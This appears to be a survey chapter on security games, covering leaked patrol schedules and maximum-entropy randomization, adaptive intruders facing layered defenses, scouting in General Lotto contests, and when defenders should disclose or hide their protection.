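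### Computing odds against a leak

Xu and colleagues assume a smaller leak, from a single target, and model it in two ways. In the probabilistic model, target i leaks with probability pᵢ, and nothing leaks with probability p₀. In the adversarial model, the attacker chooses which target to inspect and sees it with probability 1 − p₀.

In both models the defender has to keep track of pairs of targets. Let xᵢⱼ be the probability that targets i and j both have guards, and let xᵢᵢ be the coverage of target i. As before, r and c are her payoffs from an attack on a guarded and an unguarded target. If target i leaks, the days when it has a guard contribute

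Gᵢ = the smallest value, over all targets j, of rⱼ·xᵢⱼ + cⱼ·(xᵢᵢ − xᵢⱼ)

to her expected result, and the days when it has none contribute

Oᵢ = the smallest value, over all targets j, of rⱼ·(xⱼⱼ − xᵢⱼ) + cⱼ·(1 − xᵢᵢ − xⱼⱼ + xᵢⱼ).

With fixed pairs in the four-target game, for instance, x₁₃ is 0 and x₁₁ is 2/3, so G₁ and O₁ are both −2/3 and add up to −4/3. If u is her result when nothing leaks, the probabilistic model has her maximize

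p₀·u + p₁·(G₁ + O₁) + p₂·(G₂ + O₂) + …

In the adversarial model, the defender maximizes p₀·u plus (1 − p₀) times the smallest of the sums Gᵢ + Oᵢ. Both are linear programs, which computers usually solve quickly.

The xᵢⱼ must come from an actual probability distribution over placements. Without leaks, the defender can work with the coverages alone, because any coverages between 0 and 1 that add up to k are achievable. No comparably short test exists for pairs unless a famous conjecture in computer science is false, and listing every placement soon becomes impractical, since 10 guards can be placed on 20 targets in 184,756 ways.

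When there are too many placements to list, the usual method is to start with a few and repeatedly search for another worth adding. Without leaks, the defender can do this search by ranking the targets and taking the top k. With leaks, the value of guarding one target depends on which others have guards. The search then includes, as a special case, the problem of finding the k people in a social network with the most friendships among them. That problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case efficiently. The search is manageable if only a few targets can leak, because the defender can try every combination of guards at those targets and rank the rest.

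### Drawing placements with maximum entropy

A simpler remedy keeps the coverages that are best without a leak and spreads the probability over as many placements as possible, with entropy as the measure of spread. If the defender draws placement s with probability θₛ, the entropy is −Σ θₛ·ln θₛ. She chooses the probabilities with the highest entropy among those that give these coverages. When the coverages are equal, as in the ten-target example, she draws uniformly from all 120 placements.

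When the coverages differ, each target i gets a weight αᵢ, and the probability of a placement is proportional to the product of its targets' weights. Xu and colleagues found an efficient way to draw from these odds without listing the placements. Let T(i, j) be the total weight of all the ways to place i guards among the first j targets. It follows from smaller cases:

T(i, j) = T(i, j − 1) + αⱼ·T(i − 1, j − 1).

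The program then goes through the targets from last to first. When it reaches target j with i guards left, it places one there with probability αⱼ·T(i − 1, j − 1)/T(i, j).

In the four-target game, the weights are 2.73 for targets 1 and 2 and 1 for targets 3 and 4. Target 4 gets a guard with probability 1/3. Target 3 gets one with probability 0.15 if target 4 is guarded and 0.42 if it isn't. Any remaining guards go to targets 1 and 2. If target 1 leaks, the defender gets about −0.91 with these probabilities, slightly worse than the −8/9 from the "all pairs" scheme in the table, which suits a leak at that target. But she can use these probabilities without knowing which target will leak.

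The older method, comb sampling, never uses more than n + 1 placements for n targets. It lays the targets end to end as bars whose lengths are their coverages, cuts the row into k pieces of length 1, picks one random position between 0 and 1, and guards whichever target lies at that position in each piece. This gives every target the right coverage. In the four-target game it uses three placements, each a third of the time: targets 1 and 2, targets 1 and 3, and targets 2 and 4. An attacker who sees a guard at target 1 knows that target 4 is open, so the defender gets −4/3, as she does with fixed pairs. Shuffling the targets before every draw largely fixes this, because the method then uses a huge number of placements.

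Xu and colleagues compared these methods under hypothetical leaks, using payoffs from the checkpoint system at Los Angeles airport and simulated games with 20 targets and 10 guards. A leak from a single target lowered the defender's result dramatically, and more so when the attacker chose the target. With the optimal odds, the defender lost about half as much to the leak as with comb sampling in the simulated games, and about 65% as much on the airport data.

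Maximum entropy and shuffled comb sampling performed almost identically. When any target in the simulated games might leak at random, both came close to the optimum and ran in seconds, while the optimal method took about three minutes per game. If only a few known targets can leak, the optimal method is worth the extra time. It came close to the no-leak result in simulated games with five such targets.

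### Patrols and air marshals

Leaks are especially damaging when guards move, because a patrol's position in the morning limits where it can be in the afternoon. *Mitigating the Curse of Correlation in Security Games by Entropy Maximization* (Xu, Dughmi and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of two rangers who protect four areas of a park in the morning, at noon and in the afternoon. A standard algorithm achieves the intended coverage probabilities by randomizing among only three patrol plans, so a poacher who watches one area in the morning can always identify an area that will be unguarded in the afternoon. Field studies in Uganda and Zambia report that some poachers do monitor rangers before planning a hunt.

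Xu and colleagues give two reasons not to work out the best odds against a particular leak. A defender who knew which targets leak would usually have fixed the leak already, and an attacker can spread a false rumor of a leak to make her move guards away from the target he wants. In their simulated games with 20 targets and 6 patrollers, odds tailored to a particular leak beat maximum entropy only when the defender was right about the leak. They did worse when she was unsure which target leaked and when the attacker had invented the leak.

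Maximum-entropy patrols are harder to compute than maximum-entropy checkpoints. The general problem is #P-hard (at least as hard as counting the solutions to an NP-hard puzzle), even with only two time periods. Efficient exact methods exist for air marshals on round trips and for small numbers of patrollers, which are usual in parks. For other cases, Xu and colleagues propose a faster approximate method, which usually did slightly worse in their tests.

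In simulations with two patrollers and nine areas, the attacker watched some areas in the first period and struck in the last. With nine periods, maximum entropy kept the attacker's result close to what he got with no leak, even when he had watched six of the nine areas. The standard algorithm did worse the more areas he watched. Maximum entropy works so well here because a patroller's first position becomes less useful for predicting where she is as time passes. An attacker who strikes soon after watching would gain more, and in simulations with fewer periods the defender did fall further short of the no-leak result.

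For air marshals, Xu and colleagues compared maximum entropy with ASPEN, which they call the leading algorithm for scheduling marshals at scale. With 100 flights to protect, ASPEN used 53 different placements on average, while 100,000 maximum-entropy draws produced 99,997. ASPEN also became more vulnerable as the marshals covered a larger share of the flights, because it needed fewer placements to reach the right coverages. Maximum entropy does not change the coverages, so an agency can add it to an existing system without recalculating them. In January 2018, a version was in testing for the Federal Air Marshal Service.

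### Attackers who learn on the way in

So far the attacker has looked first and then struck once, but an intruder in a computer network can also learn from the attack itself. Suppose a defender hides one lock at random in one of two corridors. An attacker with a single try succeeds half the time. If a locked door only delays him, he can then take the other corridor, so he always succeeds.

Kouam and Rass start from a game in which the intruder commits to a whole route in advance. They drop this assumption because real intruders reconsider at each machine they capture. In *How Deep Is Your Defense-in-Depth?* and a later version, *Security Games with Layered Defenses* (2026), Ling, Černý and colleagues study how a defender should prepare for such an attacker. In their game, several separate paths lead to one critical system, and each has a series of controls, such as a firewall, a password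 check and a virus scanner. The defender divides a fixed amount of delay among the controls. The attacker knows the division and how likely each attempt is to work, so no placement is hidden from him. He learns on the way which attempts fail, and each failure makes the next attempt on that control less likely to succeed.

Suppose the attacker can pass one control with probability 0.8 on the first attempt and 0.6 on the second, and a control on another path with probability 0.7. He starts with the first control and switches paths if he fails. With long paths and many controls, the number of possible plans is enormous, but Ling and colleagues show that the best plan is always to continue on the path with the highest score, called a Gittins index. A path's score depends only on how far he has come on that path and how often he has failed at its current control.

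A defender can waste most of her budget if she assumes the attacker is less sophisticated than he is. In one example, all but one of k paths begin with an easy control followed by an impassable one. A greedy attacker, who always tries the control he is most likely to pass next, tries all these dead ends first. The best defense against him spends less than 1/k of the budget on the open path and the rest on delaying him at the entrances to the dead ends. That delay is wasted on an attacker who plans ahead, because he goes straight to the open path.

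In the simulations, an attack that takes time T gives the attacker a payoff of e^(−λT), where λ sets how quickly the payoff falls with delay. This is also his chance of finishing before he is caught, if he runs a constant risk λ of detection per unit of time. With five paths, three controls on each and λ = 2, a defender who planned for a greedy attacker expected him to succeed 15% of the time. The best attacker succeeded 51% of the time against that defense, and 27% against one designed for him. Across all the settings that Ling and colleagues report for this type of control, planning for the greedy attacker multiplied the best attacker's payoff by 1.2 to 2.6. These figures assume that the defender knows the success probabilities, which Ling and colleagues describe as among the hardest things to estimate in cybersecurity.

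Treating paths as separate is a simplification, because one captured machine often opens many routes. Tan, Chin and Ling (2026), in *Security Games on Series-Parallel Attack Graphs with Adaptive Attackers*, extend the scoring rule to networks whose routes branch and rejoin. In their example, the attacker can spend 2.5 units of time on one slow control, which he always breaks, or one unit on a gateway that leads to 20 quick controls, each with a 10% chance of success. If he treats the 20 routes as separate, he counts a new gateway break-in for each, so he chooses the slow control and gets 0.082. He gets 0.177 if he recognizes that one break-in opens all 20. A defender who assesses this network route by route would underestimate the threat by more than half.

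## Scouting in Colonel Blotto and General Lotto contests

In a Colonel Blotto game, both sides divide their forces among several fields. An attacker who learns the defender's placement still has to match the forces he finds, whereas in a security game he can strike any target he finds unguarded. Knowing the placement is therefore worth less to a Blotto attacker with few troops, and a simplified version of the game shows how much less.

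### Budgets that hold on average

In a Blotto game, a soldier sent to one field can't be used on another. Hart (2008), in *Discrete Colonel Blotto and General Lotto Games*, relaxed this constraint by introducing the General Lotto game, in which each side's forces must stay within its budget only on average. A defender with a budget of 100 troops can send 180 on one occasion if she sends fewer on others. Researchers can then study each field separately.

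Suppose the attacker has an average of B troops for a field and the defender has R, with B no larger than R. The larger force wins, and the attacker wins ties. Hart's solution gives the attacker a chance of

B/(2R).

He wins half the time if their forces are equal and a quarter of the time if he has half as many troops as she does.

The defender does best by drawing her force uniformly between 0 and 2R. An attacking force of x then wins with probability x/(2R), so each soldier adds the same amount to the attacker's chances, and he can't gain by concentrating his troops or spreading them out. The attacker does best by sending no troops with probability 1 − B/R and otherwise drawing his force uniformly from the same range. Each of the defender's soldiers then lowers his chances by the same amount, so she can't reduce them below B/(2R).

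### An attacker with scouts

*General Lotto Games with Scouts* (Brethouwer, van Ginkel and Lindelauf, 2024) adds reconnaissance to this game. According to Brethouwer (2024), in *Contemporary Conflicts and Crises*, the problem came from the Dutch army's robotics unit, which asked how to divide a force of autonomous vehicles that had to retake a river area with several bridges, and what scouting drones would add. Below, the scouting side is the attacker and the scouted side is the defender.

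The defender commits her force first. With scouting probability u, the attacker learns its exact size before he commits his own; otherwise he learns nothing. If he sees her force, he should either match it exactly, since he wins ties, or send nothing. His budget B has to cover both the times he sees her force and the times he doesn't.

With best play on both sides, he wins with probability

- B/R, if B/R is at most u,
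- (u + B/R)/2, if B/R is between u and 1,
- 1 − (1 − u)²/(2(B/R − u)), if B/R is at least 1.

| Attacker's force as a share of the defender's | u = 0 | u = 0.2 | u = 0.5 | u = 0.8 | u = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 35% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 50% | 60% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
| 2 | 75% | 82% | 92% | 98% | 100% |

An attacker with half as many troops as the defender doubles his chance of winning if he sees her force half of the time, but scouting more often than that doesn't help him. If their forces are equal and he sees hers a fraction u of the time, his chance of winning is (1 + u)/2. In that case more scouting always helps him, and he is certain to win if he always sees her force.

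Scouting can raise a weaker attacker's chance of winning from B/(2R) to at most B/R. He reaches this limit when his scouting probability equals B/R, the ratio of his force to the defender's. An attacker with a tenth of her troops therefore needs to see her force only one time in ten to cancel the entire benefit of hiding it. She still wins 90% of the time because he has too few troops to fight more often.

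### How each side adapts

Matching every force he sees costs the attacker uR on average, however the defender varies her numbers. That leaves him B − uR for the occasions when he sees nothing, or an average of

(B − uR)/(1 − u)

for each of them. On those occasions the two sides play an ordinary Lotto game, with this amount as his budget.

In one example, a defender has 100 troops, an attacker has 50, and the attacker scouts the defender's force with probability 0.2. The defender draws her force uniformly between 0 and 200, as she would if he had no scouts. Matching her force when he sees it uses 20 of his troops on average across all contests. That leaves 30 for the 80% of contests he doesn't scout, or 37.5 per unscouted contest. In those, he stays away 62.5% of the time and otherwise draws his force from the same range as hers. He wins every contest he scouts and 37.5/200, or about 19%,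 of the rest, for a total of 35%.

He can't do better than this against her uniform draws. If he sends x troops blindly, they win with probability x/200, but the same troops win for certain if they match a force he has seen. He should therefore match every force he sees, which gains him an average of one half per sighting over sending the same troops blindly. His total is B/(2R) + u/2, the formula for this case. She can't do better either, because each soldier she sends on an unseen occasion lowers his chances by the same amount.

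If the scouting probability u is higher than B/R, the attacker's budget is too small to match every force he sees. He sends nothing when he has no information, and when he sees a force he matches it with probability B/(uR), whatever its size. The defender's best response is to send exactly R every time instead of randomizing.

Randomness protects the defender in every unscouted version of the game, but an attacker with good scouts can choose to fight when her force happens to be small. Suppose he can send 50 troops on average and sees her force exactly, while she draws it uniformly between 0 and 200. He could match every force of up to 50 and match any larger force of x with probability 50/x. This uses at most 50 troops on average, and he would win about 60% of the time. If she sends 100 every time, each victory takes 100 troops, so he can win at most half the time. Over many equal fields,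 her best plan is to spread her troops evenly and let him see the allocation.

An outnumbered defender should gamble more as the attacker's scouting improves. Suppose she can send 100 troops on average and the attacker can send 200. If he has no scouts, she sends no troops half of the time and otherwise sends between 0 and 400. If he sees her force half of the time, matching it takes only 50 of his troops on average. That leaves 150 for the other half, or 300 on each unseen occasion. She is then outnumbered three to one when he can't see her, so her best strategy is to send no troops two thirds of the time and otherwise send between 0 and 600.

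Bunching her troops in this way gives her a substantial force in some of the contests where his scouts see nothing, though it doesn't make the scouts more expensive or less accurate. She wins a sixth of the contests where they see nothing, or about 8% of all contests, compared with 25% when he has no scouts. She has some chance of winning as long as his scouts sometimes miss her.

### What scouting is worth in troops

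If the attacker is outnumbered but has enough troops to match everything he sees, each 0.1 increase in the scouting probability helps him as much as adding troops equal to 10% of the defender's force. In the example with 50 troops against 100 and a scouting probability of 0.2, he can raise his chance of winning from 35% to 40% either by scouting with probability 0.3 or by bringing 60 troops.

The exchange rate falls to zero once he sees more than he can match. If he outnumbers her, it rises to

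1 + 2(B/R − 1)/(1 − u).

When the attacker has twice the defender's troops and a scouting probability of 0.5, a small improvement in scouting is worth five times as much to him as the corresponding increase in force. Perfect scouting guarantees a strong attacker victory, whereas more troops help him only when he does not know the defender's allocation, and never make victory certain.

To win 90% of the time, an attacker without scouts needs five times the defender's force. He needs 1.75 times her force if he sees her force half of the time, and an equal force if he sees it 80% of the time. If he sees it 90% of the time, he needs only 0.9 times her force, and more scouting does not lower this figure.

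Brethouwer and colleagues also ask how an attacker should divide a fixed budget between troops and scouts. If perfect scouting costs less than a force equal to the defender's, he should buy both even with a small budget. If it costs more, he should buy only troops until his budget passes a threshold. Suppose a force equal to the defender's costs 1 and perfect scouting costs 2. With a budget of up to 1.5, he should buy only troops. As his budget rises from 1.5 to 3, he should buy more scouts and fewer troops, until at 3 he has perfect scouting and exactly as many troops as the defender. He then always wins, whereas spending all 3 on troops would give him an 83% chance of winning.

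These budget results assume that every gain in scouting costs the same. Brethouwer and colleagues acknowledge that the last details are usually much harder to get than the first, which would weaken the case for near-perfect scouting. They compare their findings with the war in Ukraine and argue that Ukraine has excellent intelligence but at some point lacks the forces to use more of it. They use the war as an illustration and don't test the model on data from it.

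### Several fields

Brethouwer and colleagues split the game with several fields into two stages. Each side first divides its total force among the fields without seeing the other's division. They then play the scouting game on each field separately, with those amounts as their average budgets. Fields can differ in value and in how often the attacker sees what is there.

The defender can always limit the attacker to what he would win if the ratio of forces were B/R on every field. When she has more troops than the attacker, she does this by sending twice as many troops per unit of value to the fields where his scouting probability is above B/R as to the others. On those fields he can use all of his troops against forces he has seen, so each of his troops is twice as effective.

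Suppose there are three equally valuable fields, and the attacker has half as many troops as the defender. He sees her troops with probability 0 on the first field, 0.2 on the second and 0.8 on the third. She puts a quarter of her troops on each of the first two fields and half on the third, and he does best to divide his troops in the same proportions. He then wins the fields with probabilities of 25%, 35% and 50%, which gives him about 37% of the total value on average. The game is solved in this case because he can guarantee himself that average share and she can prevent him from getting more.

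In other cases the two guarantees differ. If the forces are equal and the attacker sees everything on every field, Brethouwer and colleagues show only that he wins between 75% and 100% of the value. The lower figure arises, for example, with two equal fields and 100 troops on each side. If he assigns 50 troops to each field and she puts almost all of hers on one, he takes the other field for certain. On the crowded field, his average budget of 50 lets him match her force only half the time, so he wins 75% of the value overall. He could do better by guessing which field she will crowd, but she could then randomize her choice. The true value remains unknown, as does the best way to distribute a few scouts among fields that are harder or easier to observe.

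Adding up the value of the fields also misrepresents a system that fails if the attacker breaks in anywhere. Paarporn and Marden solve the Lotto game for such a system, without scouting. With n points to defend, the defender does as badly as she would in an ordinary Lotto game against an attacker with n times the budget. With ten points and equal budgets, she keeps him out only 5% of the time. Her best strategy is to draw one random amount and put it at every point, while he puts everything on one point chosen at random. Scouting would be especially damaging here, since an attacker who sees the defenses at one point would know them at all ten.

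### Knowing what the fields are worth

An attacker can also use reconnaissance to find out which fields matter. In *Characterizing the interplay between information and strength in Blotto games*, Paarporn, Chandan and colleagues (2019) give this knowledge to the weaker side. The stronger side knows only the probability of each possible set of field values, and neither side sees where the other's troops are.

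In their first game, two players with hard budgets compete over two fields. A coin toss decides which field is more valuable, and only one player learns the result. Suppose one field holds 80% of the value and the other 20%, and the informed player has 60 troops while its opponent has 100. The informed player sends all 60 to the more valuable field. Its opponent can send more than 60 to only one field and has to guess which, so the informed player wins the more valuable field half of the time. It gets 40% of the total value on average, compared with 25% without the information. Its average share stays below half however unequal the fields are.

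In a contest over three fields where budgets need to hold only on average, information can be worth more than a larger force. If one field holds nearly all of the value and only one side knows which, that side can put all of its troops there while its opponent spreads its own over all three. With equal forces, the informed side would win about 83% of the value, and it could give up as much as two thirds of its troops for the information and still break even. This share falls quickly as the fields become more alike. If the two lesser fields are each worth half as much as the main one, the informed side should give up no more than about 20%.

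A side with at most a third of its opponent's troops wins three times as much if it learns which of three fields holds all the value. Learning the opponent's exact numbers at best doubles a weaker side's chances in the scouting game. An attacker with few troops may therefore do better to study which targets are valuable than how well they are defended. This comparison is rough, because Paarporn and colleagues chose unusually symmetrical fields to make their game solvable.

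### Fixed stocks, inexact counts and travel time

Real armies and security teams have a fixed stock, so a budget that holds only on average can be misleading. The outnumbered defender in the example has 100 troops, but her best strategy sometimes calls for 600. She can send 600 if she has 1,000 troops for ten fields, but not if the 100 are all she has. Hart's *Allocation Games with Caps* solves a version of the Lotto game with an upper limit on each draw, but without scouts.

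Without scouting, the General Lotto formula usually approximates the Colonel Blotto game well. Paarporn and Marden report that with n equal fields, the two give exactly the same result if the weaker side has at least 2/n of the stronger side's force, or a fifth with ten fields. Below this level, the formula can overstate the weaker side's result. With ten fields, an attacker with less than a tenth of the defender's troops wins nothing if the defender spreads hers evenly, but the formula gives him up to 5%. When troops come in whole units, *Non-symmetric discrete Colonel Blotto game* shows that Lotto solutions carry over if each side can produce the required random amounts from its actual stock.

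None of these results covers contests with scouts, but simple cases suggest that the scouting formula is approximately right. If a defender spreads 100 troops evenly over ten equally valuable fields, an attacker who has 50 troops and sees all of hers can match her on five fields. Those fields hold 50% of the value, as the formula predicts.

The result also depends on whether the attacker's average budget applies across all scouting readings or after each one. Brethouwer and colleagues let him save troops when he sees nothing and use them when he sees something, an assumption that suits ammunition or a shared reserve. If he had to keep to the same average after every reading, they expect the defender would alternate between sending nothing and sending far more than his budget. With equal forces and perfect scouting, she could send nothing half of the time and twice his budget the other half.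 He would win every contest in which she sent nothing and half of the others, or 75% overall instead of 100%.

*The Value of Compromising Strategic Intent in General Lotto Games* (Díaz-García, Paarporn and Marden, 2024) uses this stricter budget and replaces the exact count with a sensor that shows only whether the opposing force is above a fixed threshold. In the paper's example, the side with the sensor has 10 troops against 7, and a threshold of 13 raises its chance of winning from 65% to 73.5%. An exact count would raise it to 82.5%, so one yes-or-no reading provides about half of the benefit. For an attacker with 50 troops against 100, the paper's formulas put the best threshold at 100, which raises his chance from 25% to 33%, compared with 50% for an exact count. A threshold provides no benefit if it is so badly chosen that the sensor always gives the same reading.

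An attacker who undercounts by one soldier loses the contest and wastes his whole force, but he can allow for errors if he knows roughly how large they are. If he has half as many troops as the defender and adds 10% to every count to be safe, he uses 10% more troops for each victory, so he wins about 45% of the time instead of 50%. Brethouwer and colleagues leave deliberately false signals to future work. In *Games with Planned Actions and Scouting* (2024), both sides receive readings that are sometimes wrong, and either can abandon its plan and restart the game. The defender has no such option in the scouting model.

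The scouting formula also assumes that each side knows the other's total force and that the defender announces nothing in advance. *Strategically revealing capabilities in General Lotto games* (2022) relaxes the first assumption, and *Strategically revealing intentions in General Lotto games* (2021) relaxes the second.

The least realistic assumption may be that the attacker can match a force as soon as he sees it. Guan, Shishika and colleagues (2023) point out in *Dynamic Adversarial Resource Allocation* that most Blotto models leave out the time it takes to move troops. In their game, each side can move its robots only one step per turn along a network, and the defender has to react to the attacker. In one example, she starts with two robots at each of three sites against two attackers. A careless move leaves one site with only one robot, and both attackers reach it before she can correct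 the mistake.

In *Path Defense in Dynamic Defender-Attacker Blotto Games (dDAB) with Limited Information*, Chen, Ferguson and colleagues (2022) study a defender who loses if her robots are ever outnumbered at any point on a path. They calculate how much force she needs depending on how far she can see. If the path has 23 points and she sees only attackers who are already on it, she needs 23 times their force to be safe on any network. She needs 15 times their force if she can see one step beyond the path, and three times if she can see ten steps. Even with a complete view of the network she still needs three times their force, because her robots take time to move and have to be close enough to respond. Never being outnumbered is a demanding standard, but an attacker who has to bring up troops after a sighting faces the same delay.

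The scouting probability should include only sightings that leave the attacker time to act. An attacker with half the defender's force who sees every placement but can respond in time to only one in five wins 35% of the time, compared with 50% if he could always respond.

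## Publishing defenses or hiding them

In the scouting games, one side's gain was always the other's loss, so nothing the attacker learned could help the defender. But if protection costs money and the attacker has something to lose, the defender may want him to know how well she is defended.

### Deterring an attack

Suppose a defender pays 1 for each day that she guards her only target. An attack costs her 10 if the target is open and nothing if a guard is there. The attacker gains 10 if he finds the target open, loses 5 if a guard catches him, and gets 0 if he stays away. If she guards the target with probability x, an attack gives him an average of

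10·(1 − x) − 5·x = 10 − 15x,

so he attacks if x is below two thirds and stays away if it is above.

If the attacker can see how likely the defender is to guard the target, she guards it slightly more than two thirds of the time. He never attacks, and her average loss is about 0.67 a day.

If he can't see her odds, they can't deter him. If he never attacked, she would save money by leaving the target open, and if she left it open, he would attack. In the simultaneous-play equilibrium she still guards the target two thirds of the time, but he attacks on one day in ten. That is just often enough to justify a guard, because a 10% chance of losing 10 is an expected loss of 1, which is what a guard costs. She loses 1 a day on average, 0.67 from paying guards and 0.33 from successful attacks. She would therefore gain if he got better at observing her odds.

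The defender still has to hide the placement. If the attacker could see each morning whether the target had a guard, she would have to guard it every day and would lose 1 a day. She loses the same amount if he knows nothing, but only 0.67 a day if he knows just the odds that the target is guarded.

The attacker doesn't have to check the defender's odds often for this to work. If she quietly stopped guarding the target, she would save 0.67 a day but lose 10 on any day when he had found out. She therefore does worse by stopping if the chance that he has found out is more than one in fifteen. An attacker who understands this can expect her to keep guarding the target even when he hasn't looked.

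When the penalty for being caught is heavier, the defender can deter an attacker with less guarding. If the attacker loses 15 when a guard catches him, the defender needs to guard the target only 40% of the time. Bier (2005), in *Choosing What to Protect*, considers everything an attacker gives up by attacking, including foreign aid he might lose and the chance to attack other enemies instead. As these losses rise from a low level, protection becomes more valuable because it deters more attackers. Once the losses are high, few attackers would attack anyway, and the defender can spend less. Hausken (2014), in *Choosing What to Protect When Attacker Resources and Asset Valuations Are Uncertain*, finds a similar rise and fall in defensive spending as the attacker's resources grow.

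Visible defenses can also make an attacker try harder. In a model by Zhuang and Bier (2007), the attacker sees the defenses and then chooses how much effort to put into an attack. Stronger defenses may lead him to reduce his effort, because attacking has become less profitable, or to increase it, to make up for his lower chance of success.

### Pushing attacks toward other targets

An attacker who is determined to strike somewhere may still change his target. In Bier's main model, the defender divides her spending among several targets, and the attacker sees the allocation and strikes one target. She doesn't know how much he values each target, but she knows how likely each possibility is.

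Bier argues that this defender should publish her spending. As with committing to odds, she does at least as well as under secrecy, and she may do better by visibly protecting her most valuable targets to steer the attacker toward those she values less. *A sequentially variant Blotto game with one-sided and incomplete information* (2024) studies a related model with two sites. If the defender protects both, the attacker is more likely to attack the one where she expects to lose less.

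Because protection at one target pushes attacks toward the others, a target can be too secure. Suppose a defender has two sites, each worth 100 to her, and attacks on them succeed with probabilities p₁ and p₂. The attacker puts a share s of his total value on the first site and 1 − s on the second, and as far as she knows, s is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. He attacks the first site if s·p₁ is larger than (1 − s)·p₂, which happens with probability p₁/(p₁ + p₂). Her expected loss is therefore

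100·(p₁² + p₂²)/(p₁ + p₂).

If she can't reduce p₂ below 50%, she does best with p₁ at about 21%, for an expected loss of 41. If she makes the first site almost impregnable, her expected loss rises to nearly 50, because almost every attack then goes to the second. Bier concludes that a defender in this position would do better to throw resources away than to spend them on the safer site.

The problem is worse when the sites have separate owners. Each owner gains by pushing the attacker toward a neighbor, and in Bier's model the owners spend more in total than a single defender of all the sites would. Bier imagines a technology that makes buildings invulnerable but is so expensive that only the owners of buildings with more than 100 stories can afford it. If attackers move on to buildings with 99 stories, the owners who bought it are safer, but society has gained almost nothing.

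### When protection comes in large pieces

Bier's case for disclosure is compatible with the ten-target example, where a visible placement was useless, because Bier's defender can divide her protection as finely as she likes, and the first dollar at each target does the most good. If the three guards could each be split into tenths, the defender could visibly put three tenths of a guard at every target. If that stopped 30% of attacks, an attack would succeed 70% of the time, the same as when she secretly places three whole guards at random. If it stopped half of all attacks, the visible arrangement would be better.

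Bier uses air marshals as an example of a case for secrecy, because one marshal can't be split between flights. An agency that can cover only some flights should probably hide which ones, but if it could put a marshal on every flight, it might do well to arm them visibly.

Secrecy can be better even if protection is divisible. Bernhardt and Polborn (2010), in *Non-convexities and the gains from concealing defenses from committed terrorists*, consider terrorists who keep attacking until the defender defeats them. One defeat ends the attacks, so a country that places similar value on each of its targets should hide its defenses and allocate them at random.

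An example with two equal targets shows why. Suppose the attacker attacks one target at a time until he is defeated. A full unit of protection always defeats him, and half a unit defeats him half of the time. If the defender visibly puts a full unit at one target, he destroys the other first, so she always loses one target. If she puts half a unit at each, she loses the first target he attacks with probability 1/2 and the second with probability 1/4, or 0.75 targets on average. If she hides the full unit at a target chosen by coin toss, he attacks the protected target first half of the time, and she loses 0.5 targets on average. With ten targets and one full unit, she would lose nine targets if he could see it and an average of 4.5 if he couldn't.

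### Misjudging what the attacker wants

A defender who uses visible defenses to influence an attacker needs to know roughly what he wants. In the deterrence example, guarding the target just over two thirds of the time deters an attacker who gains 10 from success. If he gains 12 instead, he attacks every day, and her loss rises from 0.67 to about 4 a day. She could allow for such mistakes by guarding the target 80% of the time, which for 0.80 a day would deter anyone who stood to gain less than 20.

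Nikoofal and Zhuang (2015), in *On the Value of Exposure and Secrecy of Defense System*, study this problem for a government with several targets to defend against a terrorist. They find that the government gains much from disclosure only if the terrorist values the targets roughly as it does. If their values differ widely, secrecy is safer. A government that discloses its defenses may spend too much on its most valuable targets if the terrorist values targets more than it believes. If he values them less, it may suffer because it left the less valuable targets undefended. Under secrecy, it defends every target in equilibrium whatever the terrorist's values are, so misjudging those values does less harm.

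This qualifies Bier's advice more than it contradicts it. Bier's defender is uncertain about the attacker's values, but her probabilities are right, so disclosure can't hurt her on average. In Nikoofal and Zhuang's model, the government's beliefs about those values can be wrong, so it has no such guarantee.

### Hiding part of the stock

So far the attacker has known how much protection the defender has. Guo and colleagues ask whether the defender should hide some of it, using the police station with two rich districts worth 12 and a poor one worth 2. The station has one patrol on half of the days and two on the other half. On a two-patrol day, it can send both out in marked cars or disguise one. It can't pretend to have a patrol that doesn't exist.

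If the station always reveals how many patrols it has, its expected result is −6 with one patrol and −1.5 with two. Suppose instead that it always disguises the second patrol. The attacker sees one patrol every day and can't tell whether there is another. With one patrol, the station guards each rich district half the time, and with two it always guards both. Each rich district therefore has a patrol on three quarters of days, and an attack there gives the attacker 12 × 1/4 = 3 on average. This is more than the 2 he would get from the poor district, so he attacks one of the rich districts at random. On two-patrol days he always fails, so the station's result rises from −1.5 to 0, while on one-patrol days it stays at −6.

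On two-patrol days the poor district is undefended, and the attacker would go there if he knew. The disguise works because one-patrol days are common enough to make attacking a rich district worthwhile. If the station had two patrols on more than two thirds of the days, an attack on a rich district would give him less than 2 on average. He would switch to the poor district, and the station could no longer leave it undefended.

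Changing one payoff makes disclosure better. Suppose the station gains 8 if it catches the attacker in the poor district, perhaps because he is easier to arrest there. If it reveals both patrols, it still guards the poor district a quarter of the time, and the attacker still finds all three districts equally attractive. If he breaks the tie in the station's favor by attacking the poor district, the station gets 1/4·8 + 3/4·(−2) = 0.5. If it hides a patrol, he attacks a rich district and the station gets 0.

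| Police station | Reveals its stock | Disguises the second patrol |
|---|---|---|
| One patrol | −6 | −6 |
| Two patrols | −1.5 | 0 |
| Two patrols, with 8 for an arrest in the poor district | 0.5 | 0 |

Guo and colleagues prove that in a zero-sum game of this kind, a defender who can hide part of her stock never does worse in equilibrium than one who reveals it all and commits to published odds for how she will allocate it. This holds for every size of stock. The defender can still use the odds she would have published, which are just as safe when the attacker doesn't know her stock. She may also do better, because the attacker has to choose one response to several possible stocks, and it may be the wrong response to the one she has.

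The gain can also be zero. If the defender has a similar number of guards each day and would always spread them over the same targets, the attacker is indifferent among those targets whatever the defender's stock is. Guo and colleagues show that there is then an equilibrium in which the defender does no better than by revealing her stock and committing to her odds. In the ten-target example, an attacker who is going to strike anyway gains nothing by learning whether there are three guards or four.

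The defender's stock of guards matters more if the attacker might stay away. Suppose there are ten equal targets and he loses as much from failure as he gains from success. He attacks a defender he knows has three guards, because he succeeds 70% of the time, but not one he knows has six, because he succeeds only 40% of the time. If half of all defenders have three guards, half have six, and everyone hides their stock, an attack succeeds 55% of the time on average, so he attacks all of them. A defender with six guards would rather show them and avoid the attack, unless she gains as much from catching him as he loses. In that case the game is zero-sum and she prefers to be attacked. A defender with three guards gains from secrecy only if more than two thirds of defenders have six, because the attacker then stays away from everyone.

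### Hidden budgets in Lotto games

In *A General Lotto game with asymmetric budget uncertainty*, Paarporn and colleagues study the same question for contests over many battlefields. They find that a player whose hidden budget is randomly high or low never does better than it would with a fixed budget of the same average size that the opponent knew. It does equally well if the two possible amounts are fairly close, and worse if they are far apart.

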